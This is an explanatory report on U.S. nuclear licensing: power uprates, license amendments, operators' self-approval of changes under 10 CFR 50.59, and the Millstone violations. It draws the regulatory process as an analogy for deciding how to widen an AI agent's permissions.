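# Nuclear License Amendments and Power Uprates as a Model for Expanding What an AI System May Do

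## What does a reactor's license permit, and who can change it?

A nuclear power plant in the United States may run only under a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian reactors, and only within the limits that the license sets. For example, the NRC's *Renewed Facility Operating License No. DPR-30* allows Quad Cities Unit 2, a reactor in Illinois, to produce at most 2,957 megawatts of heat. The limit was 2,511 megawatts when the operator asked to raise it, according to the NRC's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact*, so the request was for nearly 18 percent more heat from the same reactor. Such an increase is called a power uprate. It is one kind of license amendment, a decision by which the NRC changes what a running plant may do.

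Three documents set most of a plant's operating envelope, the range of conditions and actions allowed at the plant. The license itself is short, at eleven pages before the appendices for Quad Cities Unit 2. That license names the owners, expires at midnight on December 14, 2032, and lists conditions lettered from A to CC. Some conditions are broad, while others cover individual pieces of pipework. Condition D, for example, requires that three of the four valves in the piping between two coolant loops stay shut whenever the reactor runs.

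The technical specifications, an appendix to the license, set the day-to-day operating limits: which safety equipment must work, how often staff must test it, and how long the plant may keep running when some of it is broken. One entry requires a test every six years of how much unfiltered air leaks into the control room, where staff would have to stay during an accident. Only a license amendment can change the technical specifications.

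The safety analysis report is by far the longest of the three. In it, the operator describes the plant and analyzes specified accidents to show that the plant would survive them. The operator must keep the report up to date. The license, the NRC's rules, the operator's written commitments and these analyses together make up the licensing basis, on which permission to operate depends. The NRC's *Power Uprate Process* (2019), an instruction to the agency's staff, explains that the licensed power level is an input to many of the analyses that demonstrate a plant's safety. If that level is raised, those analyses may no longer describe the plant.

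### Heat, barriers and margins

A power reactor boils water with the heat released when uranium atoms in its fuel split. Water flowing past the fuel carries the heat away. In the boiling water reactors at Quad Cities, this water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel and goes straight to a turbine, which drives a generator. The steam then condenses and returns to the vessel as feedwater. Roughly two thirds of the heat never becomes electricity. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants* lists 171 uprates up to January 2022, totaling about 24,089 megawatts of heat but only 8,030 megawatts of electricity. At that ratio, Quad Cities Unit 2 running at its limit would generate a little under 1,000 megawatts of electricity. To get more, a utility typically loads slightly more enriched uranium or a larger share of fresh fuel, and the pipes, valves and pumps downstream must then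 handle more steam and water.

Heat is also the hazard. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, but the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat. This heat is roughly 6 percent of full power at first, or some 180 megawatts at Quad Cities, and less than 1 percent after a day. If nothing removes that heat, the fuel melts. Raising the licensed power increases the remaining heat roughly in proportion and generally leaves less time to act before damage begins.

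Three physical barriers stand between the radioactive material and the public. The first is the sealed metal tubes that hold the fuel pellets. The second is the reactor coolant pressure boundary. *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the eCFR's online edition of the NRC's main reactor licensing rules, defines it as the vessel, piping, pumps and valves that hold the coolant under pressure. The outermost barrier is the containment, a strong structure built to keep in whatever escapes from the other two. In a boiling water reactor, the steam pipes pass through the containment wall on their way to the turbine, so the second barrier extends to the isolation valves on those pipes, which must be able to close in an accident.

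Because an operator can't test a plant by causing a real accident, it analyzes design-basis accidents, a fixed set of imagined failures such as the sudden break of a large coolant pipe. It must show by calculation that the safety systems would keep temperatures, pressures and radiation doses within set limits. The safety margin is the distance between a calculated or measured value and the limit at which safety is no longer assured. Analysts also make pessimistic assumptions. For instance, operators have commonly run the emergency cooling analysis at 102 percent of licensed power to allow for errors in measuring the reactor's power.

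Calculations can still be wrong, so regulators avoid relying on any one margin or barrier. Defense in depth is the practice of layering independent protections so that if one fails, others remain. The layers include the barriers, duplicate pumps and power supplies, trained staff, and off-site emergency planning. NRC rules define an exclusion area, from which the operator can order everyone out, and a surrounding low population zone, with few enough residents that authorities would have a reasonable chance of protecting them in a serious accident. The Quad Cities license also requires strategies for large fires and explosions, including the use of water spray to remove radioactive material from a release.

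Adding margin can reduce depth, as condition U of that license illustrates. After a pipe break, the emergency pumps would draw hot water from inside the containment. If that water enters a pump at too low a pressure, it forms bubbles that can keep the pump from getting enough water. The NRC allowed the operator to change its safety analysis report to count on pressure inside the containment to push the water in. The operator may count on 8 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure for the first 290 seconds, then on a schedule of lower values that ends at 1.8 from about 43 hours onward. This gives the pumps enough pressure in the calculation, but only by assuming that the containment has not leaked. A reviewer who checked only the pump margin would miss that the pumps, which protect the fuel behind the first barrier, depend on the third barrier, the containment.

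In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress set a standard of adequate protection of public health and safety. The NRC grants a license when it finds reasonable assurance of that protection, which does not require proof that an accident is impossible. For Quad Cities, the agency found reasonable assurance that the plant could operate "without endangering the health and safety of the public" and that the operator would comply with NRC rules. Neither "adequate protection" nor "reasonable assurance" is defined numerically. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant that meets its rules is safe enough, which makes it important to keep the plant and its licensing basis in agreement as both change.

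### Two routes for a change

Reactors change often because equipment wears out, suppliers stop making parts, and better methods of analysis come along. Amendment No. 297 to the Quad Cities Unit 2 license dates from July 2024, less than 52 years after the original license. That is an average of between five and six amendments a year, not counting changes that didn't need permission.

The operator can approve many other changes itself under a regulation called 10 CFR 50.59. It compares the proposed change with the safety analysis report and tests it against eight criteria. If none of them calls for NRC review, the operator makes the change and keeps a record. Operators can change their programs for managing aging equipment this way. For example, before the NRC renewed the Quad Cities license in 2004, the operator described its aging management programs in a supplement to its safety analysis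 report. The renewed license let it change those programs without asking the NRC first, even before the supplement became part of the main report, provided that it put each change through the 50.59 test.

The other route is a license amendment under 10 CFR 50.90 to 50.92. The operator applies, the NRC's staff review the application, the public may comment or request a hearing, and the operator must wait for approval before making the change. Amendments can cover routine matters. In June 2019 Exelon, which then ran Quad Cities, applied to revise several plants' administrative controls on high-radiation areas, which workers may enter only under special precautions. The NRC approved the change just over a year later in *Issuance of Amendments Revising the High Radiation Area Administrative Controls* (2020). Every increase in licensed power, however small, also requires an amendment, although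 the depth of the review varies with the type of uprate.

Whether changing a requirement takes a license amendment depends partly on which document contains it. When the NRC issued Amendment No. 195, it had the operator move certain requirements from the technical specifications to documents that the operator controls. Editing a requirement after such a move no longer automatically requires a license amendment. The set of changes that need an amendment can therefore shift even when the plant itself stays the same.

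Condition BB of the license allows the operator to sort equipment into safety classes by a risk-based process that the NRC has approved. The operator may apply that process to each component without asking the NRC each time, but it needs an amendment to change the process, for example by adopting a different method for judging earthquake risk. This avoids many applications, but it also makes the quality of the approved process matter far more than it would if the NRC reviewed each result.

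### Operator, regulator and outside experts

The operator has primary responsibility for safety. At Quad Cities, the operator is Constellation Energy Generation (formerly named Exelon Generation), which runs the plant for itself and a co-owner, MidAmerican Energy. The operator knows the plant best and writes the analyses. It also earns more when the plant produces more, which is one reason to have a regulator oversee it.

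The NRC writes the rules, decides on applications and inspects plants. Resident inspectors, NRC employees with an office at the plant, do some of the inspecting. They walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, and read the operator's records. They do not sign off beforehand on changes the operator approves itself, but they and visiting specialists can examine a sample of the operator's evaluations afterward.

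The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of technical experts established by statute, also reviews some uprates. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, it is independent of the agency's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members. Most of its meetings are open, and members of the public may ask to speak. The committee advises but cannot grant or refuse a license. Under the 2019 staff instruction, it receives the staff's draft evaluation of any uprate that would take a plant more than 7 percent above its original power, excluding small increases based on better measurement. An increase as large as the one at Quad Cities would easily exceed that threshold. The committee also receives draft evaluations of other uprates that involve important changes to the plant or raise novel issues.

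Much of this system is now under revision. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026. The first major change to the reactor rules became final only in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

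President Trump's order directed the NRC to reduce the advisory committee's staff and functions to the minimum that the statute requires, which the NRC interprets as reviewing new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards. In November 2026 the agency announced a rule that would focus the committee on safety-significant matters such as first-of-a-kind designs, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it puts the committee's expertise "where it matters most", and the committee's own chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported it. The effect on power uprates is less clear. A large uprate at an old, familiar reactor involves neither a new facility nor a new standard, so the committee may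 come to review such uprates only if the commissioners refer them.

Companies that deploy AI systems face a similar decision. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, works within permissions. For example, it can read a firm's files but not delete them, or prepare a payment but not send it. Eventually someone will want to widen those permissions, and the company will have to decide who may approve the change, what evidence to require, and how large a step to allow before reviewing the results. Reactor regulators have developed detailed answers to these questions over several decades, and some of those answers have failed in instructive ways. Regulators have also had the advantage that a reactor's power is a single measurable quantity, which an operator can raise by a known amount. It is far from obvious that an AI system's freedom to act can be measured in a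 similar way.

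## Which changes may the operator approve for itself?

An operator may change its plant without asking the NRC if the change needs no amendment to the technical specifications and meets none of the eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59. The rule covers changes to the plant or its procedures as the safety analysis report describes them, as well as tests and experiments that the report does not describe. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives the text as it stood in July 2026, when the NRC proposed to revise it.

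The rule dates from 1962, and the NRC rewrote its criteria in 1999 after reviewing how well plants still matched their safety analysis reports. *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the NRC notice announcing the rewrite, explains that the evaluation exists to identify changes that might affect the basis for licensing a plant, so that the agency can review them beforehand. An operator applying 50.59 is therefore deciding who must approve a change, not whether the change is safe. The NRC dropped the earlier rule's term for changes that needed approval, "unreviewed safety question," because it had sometimes led people to confuse the two. An operator may be confident that a change makes its plant safer and still need an amendment. Passing the 50.59 test also doesn't prove that a change is sound, which the operator's design controls and other reviews have to establish.

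### From proposal to evaluation

Operators first check whether 50.59 applies. Other regulations contain more specific tests for changes to security plans, emergency response facilities and quality assurance programs, and these replace 50.59 where they apply. Maintenance also has its own rule. According to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for the agency's inspectors, one way to tell maintenance from a change is whether the plant will return to its design condition afterward. A temporary alteration made for maintenance still needs a 50.59 review if the operator expects it to stay in place for more than 90 days at power.

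The operator also checks whether the change would require amending the technical specifications. If so, the operator must apply to the NRC anyway and does not need to work through the eight criteria.

The operator then screens the remaining proposals to decide whether each is a "change" as the rule defines it. A proposal is a change if it affects a design function (roughly, a job that the safety analysis report relies on some piece of equipment to do), how staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will do its job. In practice, only adverse effects count. Replacing a part with an equivalent one screens out, while making equipment slower, weaker or less reliable screens in, however small the effect. A proposal with both good and bad effects also screens in, because the operator may not offset one against the other at this stage.

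Indirect effects make screening harder. A safety analysis report may describe a pump but never mention its bearings, yet new bearings can affect whether the pump delivers its required flow. Extra heat from equipment with no safety role can overload a cooling system that also serves safety equipment. The NRC manual warns that an engineer who only searches the report for the name of the part might miss such effects.

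The operator does not evaluate screened-out changes against the eight criteria. In reply to a public comment, the NRC argued that doing so would be pointless because every evaluation would conclude that no amendment was required. That is true only of changes the operator has screened correctly. If it screens out a change by mistake, it also skips the more demanding analysis that might have revealed the mistake.

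For everything else, the operator writes an evaluation against all eight criteria. It must evaluate each element of a project separately unless the elements depend on each other to function, so that it can't use a reassuring change to offset a worrying one. Each criterion must also be met separately. If a new valve would make an accident rarer but a pump more likely to fail, the lower accident risk doesn't offset the higher risk of pump failure, even if the plant's core damage frequency (the calculated yearly chance of severe fuel damage) stays the same.

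If a change needs an amendment, the operator must obtain one before putting the change into effect. Large modifications can take years, however, and the NRC accepted in 1999 that an operator may sometimes install and test equipment while it waits for the amendment. It may do this only if the installation and testing do not themselves need approval, and it bears the cost if the agency later refuses.

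### The eight criteria

The rule lists its criteria as (c)(2)(i) to (viii). They fall into four groups.

| Group | The operator needs an amendment if the change would... | Does the rule tolerate a small effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Known accidents and malfunctions | (i) make an accident in the safety analysis report more frequent | Yes, if minimal |
| | (ii) make equipment important to safety more likely to malfunction | Yes, if minimal |
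| | (iii) increase the radiation dose from an accident in the report | Yes, if minimal |
| | (iv) increase the radiation dose from a malfunction in the report | Yes, if minimal |
| New kinds of accident or malfunction | (v) create the possibility of a different type of accident | No |
| | (vi) create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | No |
| Limits on barriers | (vii) exceed or alter a design limit for the fuel tubes, coolant boundary or containment | No |
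| Methods of analysis | (viii) depart from a method of calculation that the report describes | Only if the results are conservative or essentially the same |

The criteria on known accidents and malfunctions compare the changed plant with events the operator has already analyzed in its safety analysis report. They don't cover events missing from the report, so the rule has to cover new kinds as well. The operator needs an amendment if someone could reasonably conclude that the change makes a new type of accident possible under the usual assumptions of accident analysis, such as a single equipment failure and the loss of outside power. It doesn't have to prove that such an accident is impossible. A new cause of a familiar accident is not a new type, although it may make that accident more frequent. A break in a new small pipe is also not a new type if the report already analyzes a break in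 a larger pipe in the same area. The NRC manual suggests asking whether the accident would be in the report if the operator were writing it today.

A new way for equipment to malfunction requires an amendment under this criterion only if the report doesn't already cover the result. For example, a replacement valve may be able to jam in a way that the old one could not. If the report already covers a valve stuck in that position, this criterion doesn't require an amendment. The operator still has to ask whether the extra way of failing makes a malfunction more likely.

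Barrier limits are numbers such as the design pressure of the containment. Designers set them far enough from the point of failure to give confidence that the barrier will hold. The operator needs approval to exceed a limit, even by a minimal amount, or to alter it, even to make it stricter. The NRC considers these limits so fundamental to the design that it wants to review any change to them.

### How much is "more than minimal"?

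The regulation does not define "minimal". Most operators rely on *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (NEI 96-07), which the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote and negotiated with the NRC. The institute's director of licensing sent the NRC a draft with replies to the agency's comments (Pietrangelo, 1999), then a near-final version two months later (Pietrangelo, 2000). The NRC endorsed the November 2000 edition in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), also called Regulatory Guide 1.187. Operators may use other methods, which the NRC judges case by case.

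The NRC tolerates minimal increases because its original licensing decisions were never precise enough for such increases to matter. Analysts sorted accidents into broad classes, such as events likely to happen more than once in a plant's life and events not expected to happen at all. They also assumed that equipment would fail but did not estimate how often, and they compared doses with cautious limits.

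The test for accident frequency is a matter of judgment, and the NRC manual sets no percentage for it. An increase is more than minimal only if it is discernible and attributable to the change, given the uncertainty about the existing frequency. A change that moves an accident into a more frequent class always needs an amendment. Staying in the same class isn't enough to pass, because the classes are wide and an accident could become much more common within one.

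For malfunctions, the 1999 draft of NEI 96-07 proposed a number: the likelihood may rise by up to a factor of two. NRC reviewers thought this reasonable for a single component but asked where the operator should apply it. If an engineer changes a circuit breaker on an emergency diesel generator, is it the breaker, the generator or the whole electrical system whose failures may double? Pietrangelo replied with new wording that applies the factor to the component if the change affects one component, and to the system train if it affects redundant trains. (A train is one of the duplicate sets of equipment that can each do the same safety job.)

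The level at which the factor of two applies makes a large difference. Suppose the breaker causes 5 percent of the generator's failures. Doubling the breaker's failure rate makes the generator fail only about 5 percent more often. If the factor of two applied to the generator instead, the breaker could fail 21 times as often before the operator had to ask the NRC.

Operators usually judge the likelihood of malfunctions qualitatively rather than calculating it. Some changes count as a more than minimal increase in that likelihood regardless of any calculation, including one that pushes stress in a pipe above what the engineering code allows, or one that breaks a commitment to keep redundant equipment separate.

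Dose has the most exact test. The calculated dose may rise by up to 10 percent of the gap between its current value and the regulatory limit:

largest minimal increase = 0.10 × (limit − current value)

If the limit is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the calculated dose is 100 rem, the gap is 200 rem, and an increase of up to 20 rem counts as minimal. The operator could therefore approve a change that raised the dose to no more than 120 rem. The allowance shrinks as the calculated dose nears the limit. However, the operator measures each new change from the latest value, so a series of small increases can add up.

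The new dose must also stay within the guideline for that kind of accident in the Standard Review Plan, the NRC's handbook for reviewing safety analyses. For an accident while handling fuel, the guideline is 75 rem to the thyroid, well below the limit of 300 rem. A plant with a calculated dose of 100 rem for that accident would already exceed the guideline and could add only about 0.1 rem, an increase the NRC treats as within the error of the calculation. So the 20-rem allowance applies only to an accident whose guideline is at least 120 rem.

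The NRC manual gives examples showing that a change can meet one condition and fail the other. An increase from 50 to 70 rem for a fuel-handling accident meets both, because the rise of 20 is less than 10 percent of the gap between the current dose and the limit, and 70 is below the guideline of 75. An increase from 25 to 65 also stays below the guideline, but it fails because the rise of 40 exceeds the permitted 27.5. In the control room, where the limit is 5 rem to the whole body, a rise from 4 to 4.5 needs approval because the permitted increase is 0.1.

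### A pump replacement that passes

Many reactors have an auxiliary feedwater system, which sends water to the steam generators after an accident to carry heat away from the reactor. Steam generators, found in pressurized water reactors, transfer heat from the reactor's coolant to a separate supply of water. In an example from the NRC manual, a safety analysis report gives the auxiliary system's flow as 700 gallons per minute, but the pumps can now deliver only 500. The operator could repair the pumps, leave them as they are, or buy new ones of the lower capacity. Suppose it buys the new pumps and the technical specifications don't need to change.

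The lower flow adversely affects a design function, so the change needs a full evaluation. The operator repeats its accident analyses with a flow of 500 gallons per minute, using the same methods, and finds that the plant stays within every design limit for the three barriers. According to the manual, the criterion on barrier limits therefore does not require an amendment.

The operator still has to answer the other criteria. These pumps mainly respond to accidents, so suppose the operator finds that smaller ones would not cause an accident. The new pumps meet the same quality standards and have the same separation and power supplies, so they are no more likely to fail. If one does fail, the system loses a pump, which the report already covers. The repeated analyses use the same methods of calculation and show no increase in dose. The replacement passes, and the operator revises the report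 to say 500.

The plant has lost 200 gallons per minute of flow without NRC review, which the rule is meant to allow. Before 1999, an operator had to ask whether a change reduced the "margin of safety" defined in the basis for a technical specification. The current rule protects the limits themselves and lets the operator use much of the distance between them and the plant's expected performance.

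### A calculation that fails

That freedom is tolerable only if the calculated distance is real, which is why there is a criterion on methods. Condition U of the Quad Cities license allows the operator to count on containment pressure to push water into the emergency pumps. In another of the manual's examples, an operator wants to do the same at a plant whose safety analysis report shows that the pumps would have enough pressure without this help. The revised calculation would count on 5 pounds per square inch of containment pressure.

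The operator changes no pumps or pipes, but the new calculation shows more pressure available to the pumps than the old one did, and so a larger margin. Under the NRC manual, this is a departure from the method in the report, so the operator must ask for an amendment.

A method matters this much because the calculation is the main evidence that the plant would survive an accident. If an operator could adopt a more favorable method on its own authority, it could calculate a larger safety margin without changing the plant, then use that margin to justify smaller pumps or hotter operation, and every later hardware change would pass the other seven criteria. For the same reason, a hardware change is called conservative if the unchanged method gives a result further from the limit, but a change of method is called conservative if it gives a result closer to the limit, since this leaves the operator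 less room for later changes.

For example, an operator needs approval to raise the damping figure in its earthquake analysis. Damping is the rate at which a vibrating structure loses energy. If a plant's report assumes damping of 0.5 percent for its pipes, raising the figure to 2 percent lowers the calculated stresses, even though an earthquake would shake the pipes just as hard.

The operator can avoid an amendment in two ways. It may alter part of a method if the results are conservative or "essentially the same", meaning that any difference is within the margin of error for that type of analysis. The 1999 draft gives the example of moving a program from a mainframe to a workstation where the results differ by less than 1 percent. Or it may switch to another method that the NRC has already approved for the same purpose. It must then adopt the whole method with all its conditions, so it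 can't use the 2 percent damping from an approved method without the stricter assumptions that went with it.

A change to a method can be hard to distinguish from a change to its inputs. If an operator installs a different instrument, its measurement error is an input, and the operator tests the new value against the other seven criteria. If the operator stops allowing for measurement error in the calculation, it has changed the method. Both steps could improve the result by the same amount, but only the first reflects a change in the plant.

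### Why digital controls are hard to screen

Many plants were built with analog controls, and operators have been replacing them with digital ones. The criteria on malfunctions are hard to apply to these replacements because safety systems rely on duplicate equipment. If a plant has two separate cooling trains, its safety analysis report typically assumes that a single failure will disable only one. But two digital controllers that run the same program have the same software errors, so an unusual signal that freezes one may freeze the other at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If the report never considered losing both trains together, the upgrade has created a malfunction with a different result, and the operator needs an amendment.

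It is hard to establish whether such a fault is likely enough to count, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate as a pump does. In 1999, NRC staff commenting on the industry's draft wrote that the reliability of digital systems was "extremely difficult to quantify or even estimate". A test that allows the likelihood of malfunction to double is of little use if no one can estimate that likelihood.

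Not every digital upgrade has this problem. Pietrangelo's reply to the staff gave the example of a new digital feedwater control system with parts that can fail for reasons that never applied to the old one. If every failure still ends in maximum flow, minimum flow or flow stuck at its current level, and the report already covers all three, the result isn't different.

The NRC and the industry have had to revise their guidance on such cases repeatedly. The NRC endorsed industry advice on digital upgrades in 1995 and a revised version in 2002. Its inspectors later found that some operators had carried out and documented their engineering evaluations inconsistently, so in 2018 the agency clarified how to judge the likelihood of software failure qualitatively. The industry then wrote Appendix D to NEI 96-07, a supplement on digital modifications. When the NRC asked for comments on endorsing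 it, an anonymous commenter urged the agency to wait until the Boeing 737 crash investigation was finished and asked whether aviation regulators used the same digital guidance. The NRC endorsed the appendix in 2020 and revised its endorsement in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021).

Under Appendix D, the operator needs an amendment if the upgrade invalidates a basic assumption of the existing analysis of a possible malfunction, such as the assumption that a single failure cannot disable both trains. It also needs one if the plant, after the malfunction, would fail any of the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis, such as a maximum pressure.

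Under Appendix D, the question about acceptance criteria applies to the plant as a whole, whereas the original guideline had engineers compare the results of failures at the level of a component or system. A digital controller might now fail in a way that no one had analyzed for that system and still pass, provided that the basic assumptions hold and the plant stays within its limits. This makes upgrades easier, and it is reasonable if the plant-wide analysis is good. It also makes the evaluation depend more on an old document, the plant's safety analysis report. Because 50.59 is a comparison with that report, the NRC requires the operator to take the acceptance criteria from it or from the plant's licensing basis. Some reports conclude that a result is acceptable without giving a criterion. The operator may then have to search the supporting documents, and if it can't clearly identify the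 criteria, it can't use the comparison.

Digital upgrades also change how people control the plant. NEI 96-07 originally required a full evaluation of every change to the displays and controls that staff use. Appendix D lets operators screen some of these changes out. Under the 2021 guide, if a new display makes staff slower to respond, the change will generally need a full evaluation. One exception is when the safety analysis report specifies a response time and the slower response still meets it.

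### Signatures, records and inspections

The regulation requires a written evaluation explaining why the change needs no amendment, but the operator's procedures determine who must sign it. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), an earlier guide for inspectors, calls for enough detail that a designated reviewer can check the reasoning without consulting the person who prepared it. A completed checklist is not enough, although the evaluation of a minor change may be brief. Most plants' technical specifications at the time also required an on-site review group to examine changes affecting safety. The preparers and reviewers all work for the operator or on its behalf.

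The operator must keep records of changes to the plant until its license ends, and records of changed procedures, tests and experiments for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a report with a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation. By then a change may have been in use for nearly two years. The report omits everything the operator screened out. Plants generally keep screening records under their quality assurance programs, but the NRC sees them only if its inspectors ask.

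Under a 2016 procedure, NRC teams reviewed 18 to 37 samples at each site every three years. Each sample was an evaluation, a screening, or a decision about whether the rule applied. An internal NRC review (2019) reported that inspectors had found problems in only a small fraction of the samples. This is mildly reassuring about the changes they examined, but it can't rule out rare, serious errors among the far larger number that they did not review.

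The required sample has since become smaller. The NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) required a review of at least seven evaluations or screenings every four years, as part of an inspection that took about 420 hours. Inspectors were to choose complex changes to equipment that matters for risk and check that the operator had been right not to seek an amendment. In July 2026 the agency replaced that inspection with one that takes place every three years and is expected to take 175 to 210 hours.

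The new procedure, the NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), sets no minimum number of 50.59 reviews. These reviews are now one of several subjects an inspection team may choose, alongside fire protection, aging equipment and power-operated valves. The team can still request a list of the plant's 50.59 decisions from the previous four years, including screenings. The procedure includes five sample inspection plans of 175 hours each. Three set aside five hours for a 50.59 screening or evaluation, and the other two include none.

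## What did Millstone and San Onofre show about self-approval?

Much of the argument over self-approval goes back to the Millstone plant in Connecticut and the San Onofre plant in California. Millstone's operator departed from its safety analysis report for more than 16 years without writing the evaluation that 50.59 requires. San Onofre's operator wrote an evaluation for its new steam generators, and NRC inspectors found nothing wrong with it, but one of the generators leaked within a year of starting up. The NRC rewrote the rule after Millstone, but after San Onofre it kept the rule and promised better guidance and training.

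### Early fuel moves at Millstone

Every year or two, a reactor shuts down so that workers can replace some of its fuel. They store the used fuel under water in a spent fuel pool, where a cooling system removes the heat it still produces. Workers can move only the fuel they are replacing, usually about a third of the core, or they can take all of it out and later put back what is still usable. The second method, a full-core offload, puts far more heat into the pool. In either case, the longer the fuel first cools in the reactor, the less heat it adds to the pool.

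The safety analysis report for Millstone Unit 1, which Northeast Nuclear Energy Company ran, covered two cases of moving fuel from the reactor to the spent fuel pool. In the normal case, workers moved part of the core after 150 hours of cooling, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat. In the case the report labeled abnormal, they moved the whole core after 250 hours, and the pool also needed the shutdown cooling system, which normally cools the reactor.

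In practice, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), the operator began full-core offloads before the 250 hours were up in ten refueling outages between 1974 and 1991. In seven of them it waited less than 150 hours. By a common approximation, a core gives off about 15 to 20 percent more heat after 150 hours than after 250. From 1980 the operator also connected the shutdown cooling system to the pool without written procedures for doing so. It did not evaluate any of the early offloads under 50.59.

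The operator had an obvious chance to notice the mismatch in June 1988, when it applied for an amendment to store more fuel in the pool. Its supporting analysis assumed waits of 150 and 250 hours, and no one who prepared or checked the application asked whether the plant waited that long. The question came up in June 1992, but the company took until October 1993 to report that the pool might have exceeded its temperature limit of 150°F. Even then, it left out the dates of at least seven outages in which it had begun a full-core offload after less than 150 hours. The NRC, unaware of how often this had happened, recorded a violation in 1994 without formally citing the company.

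In August 1995, George Galatis, an engineer at the company, and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC to suspend Unit 1's license. They alleged that the company had knowingly violated its license for about 20 years and had obtained amendments through false statements (Taylor 1996, *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*). A few weeks before the petition, the company had applied for an amendment allowing full-core offloads as normal practice. The NRC held a public meeting near the plant on November 8 and granted the amendment, with new safeguards, the next day.

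The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency's own conduct, found that regional staff had known about the full-core offloads but had not known that the practice was inconsistent with the safety analysis report. Shirley Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, reported these findings to Senator Joseph Lieberman in November 1995 and added that the Inspector General had found no evidence of a cover-up. Jackson told the staff to re-examine the whole system under which operators change their plants without NRC approval.

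Galatis was only partly right about the law. The NRC eventually decided that the operator had broken the rules by starting offloads early without an analysis, but not by routinely offloading the full core. The word "abnormal" in the safety analysis report did not commit the operator to doing full-core offloads rarely, and the agency had itself encouraged them to reduce risk during shutdowns. Starting early had no actual safety consequences, because the heat never exceeded what the two cooling systems could remove together and the pool stayed within its temperature limit. In most of those outages, however, the peak heat exceeded what the pool's own heat exchangers could remove, so the plant relied on a second system in an arrangement for which its staff had no approved procedure.

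### How the problem spread beyond the fuel pool

When the NRC followed up the petition, it found much wider problems. Its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) describes violations at all three Millstone units. At Unit 1, the operator altered the fuel pool in 1978 and 1988 but left out half-inch holes that would let air into a return pipe and stop it from siphoning water out of the pool. It discovered the omission in August 1995. At Unit 2, a 1992 analysis for new steam generators predicted a higher peak pressure in the containment after an accident. At that pressure, staff would have had to wait 24 hours before using the containment's hydrogen monitors, while the company had told the NRC in 1984 that the wait would be about three hours.

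The company's own investigation helps explain how such things went unnoticed. According to Thompson's (1997) summary in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2*, a paper for the NRC's commissioners, the investigation found that Unit 1's safety analysis report contained errors and omissions, and that staff did not fully understand how the licensing and design documents fitted together. It also found that the procedure for updating the report would not have kept it accurate even if staff had followed it exactly. Without a reliable report to compare changes against, an operator can't use 50.59 properly.

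In August 1996 the NRC ordered an independent check, before restart, that each unit matched its licensing basis. A second order, in October, required a plan for handling employees' safety concerns. The agency had fined the company three times since 1993 for discriminating against employees who raised such concerns, and internal company reports since 1991 had described a lack of trust between staff and managers. In December 1997 the NRC proposed penalties of $2.1 million. The largest part, $1 million, was for failing to correct problems, many of which the company's staff had already identified.

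All three units stayed shut for about two years. Units 2 and 3 restarted, but the company decided in July 1998 to close Unit 1 permanently, according to the NRC's *Issuance of Final Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1999).

The problems extended beyond a single badly run company. The NRC surveyed refueling at other plants and found that nine sites, with fifteen reactors, also had to change their practices or their licensing bases. Thompson reported many discrepancies in the safety analysis reports of a number of plants. The NRC shared some responsibility, since neither it nor the industry had consistently applied the rule on updating those reports.

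### Two readings of "unreviewed safety question"

Jackson's review also exposed a long-running disagreement about what 50.59 meant. Until 1999, the Code of Federal Regulations required an operator to ask permission if a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change did so in any of three circumstances:

- The probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction already analyzed in the safety analysis report "may be increased".
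- The change might make possible an accident or malfunction of a different type.
- The change reduced the "margin of safety as defined in the basis for any technical specification".

In 1989 the industry published NSAC-125, its own guidelines for applying this test, and many operators adopted them. NRC staff thought the guidelines were generally sound but would not endorse them, because parts conflicted with the wording of the rule. For several years, operators commonly followed the guidelines even though the NRC had neither approved nor rejected them.

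*Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997) describes how the staff's reading of the rule differed from the industry guidelines. On probability, the staff took "may be increased" literally, so an operator that was merely unsure whether an accident had become more likely had to ask for approval. On consequences, the staff held that any rise in the calculated radiation dose above the figure in the safety analysis report needed approval, while the industry guidelines allowed some increases. The staff warned that operators who followed the guidelines on this point could face enforcement action.

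The margin of safety was harder still, because the rule did not define it. The staff held that a change reduced the margin if the plant no longer met an acceptance limit, a value or condition that the NRC had accepted when it reviewed the license. If the NRC had never stated such a limit, the value calculated in the safety analysis report became the limit. Suppose a plant's calculated peak pressure is 50 pounds per square inch and a change would raise it to 55. If the NRC had written that it accepted anything up to 60, the operator could go ahead, but an identical plant with no stated limit would need an amendment for the same change. Whether a change needed an amendment could therefore depend on how reviewers had written up their conclusions decades earlier.

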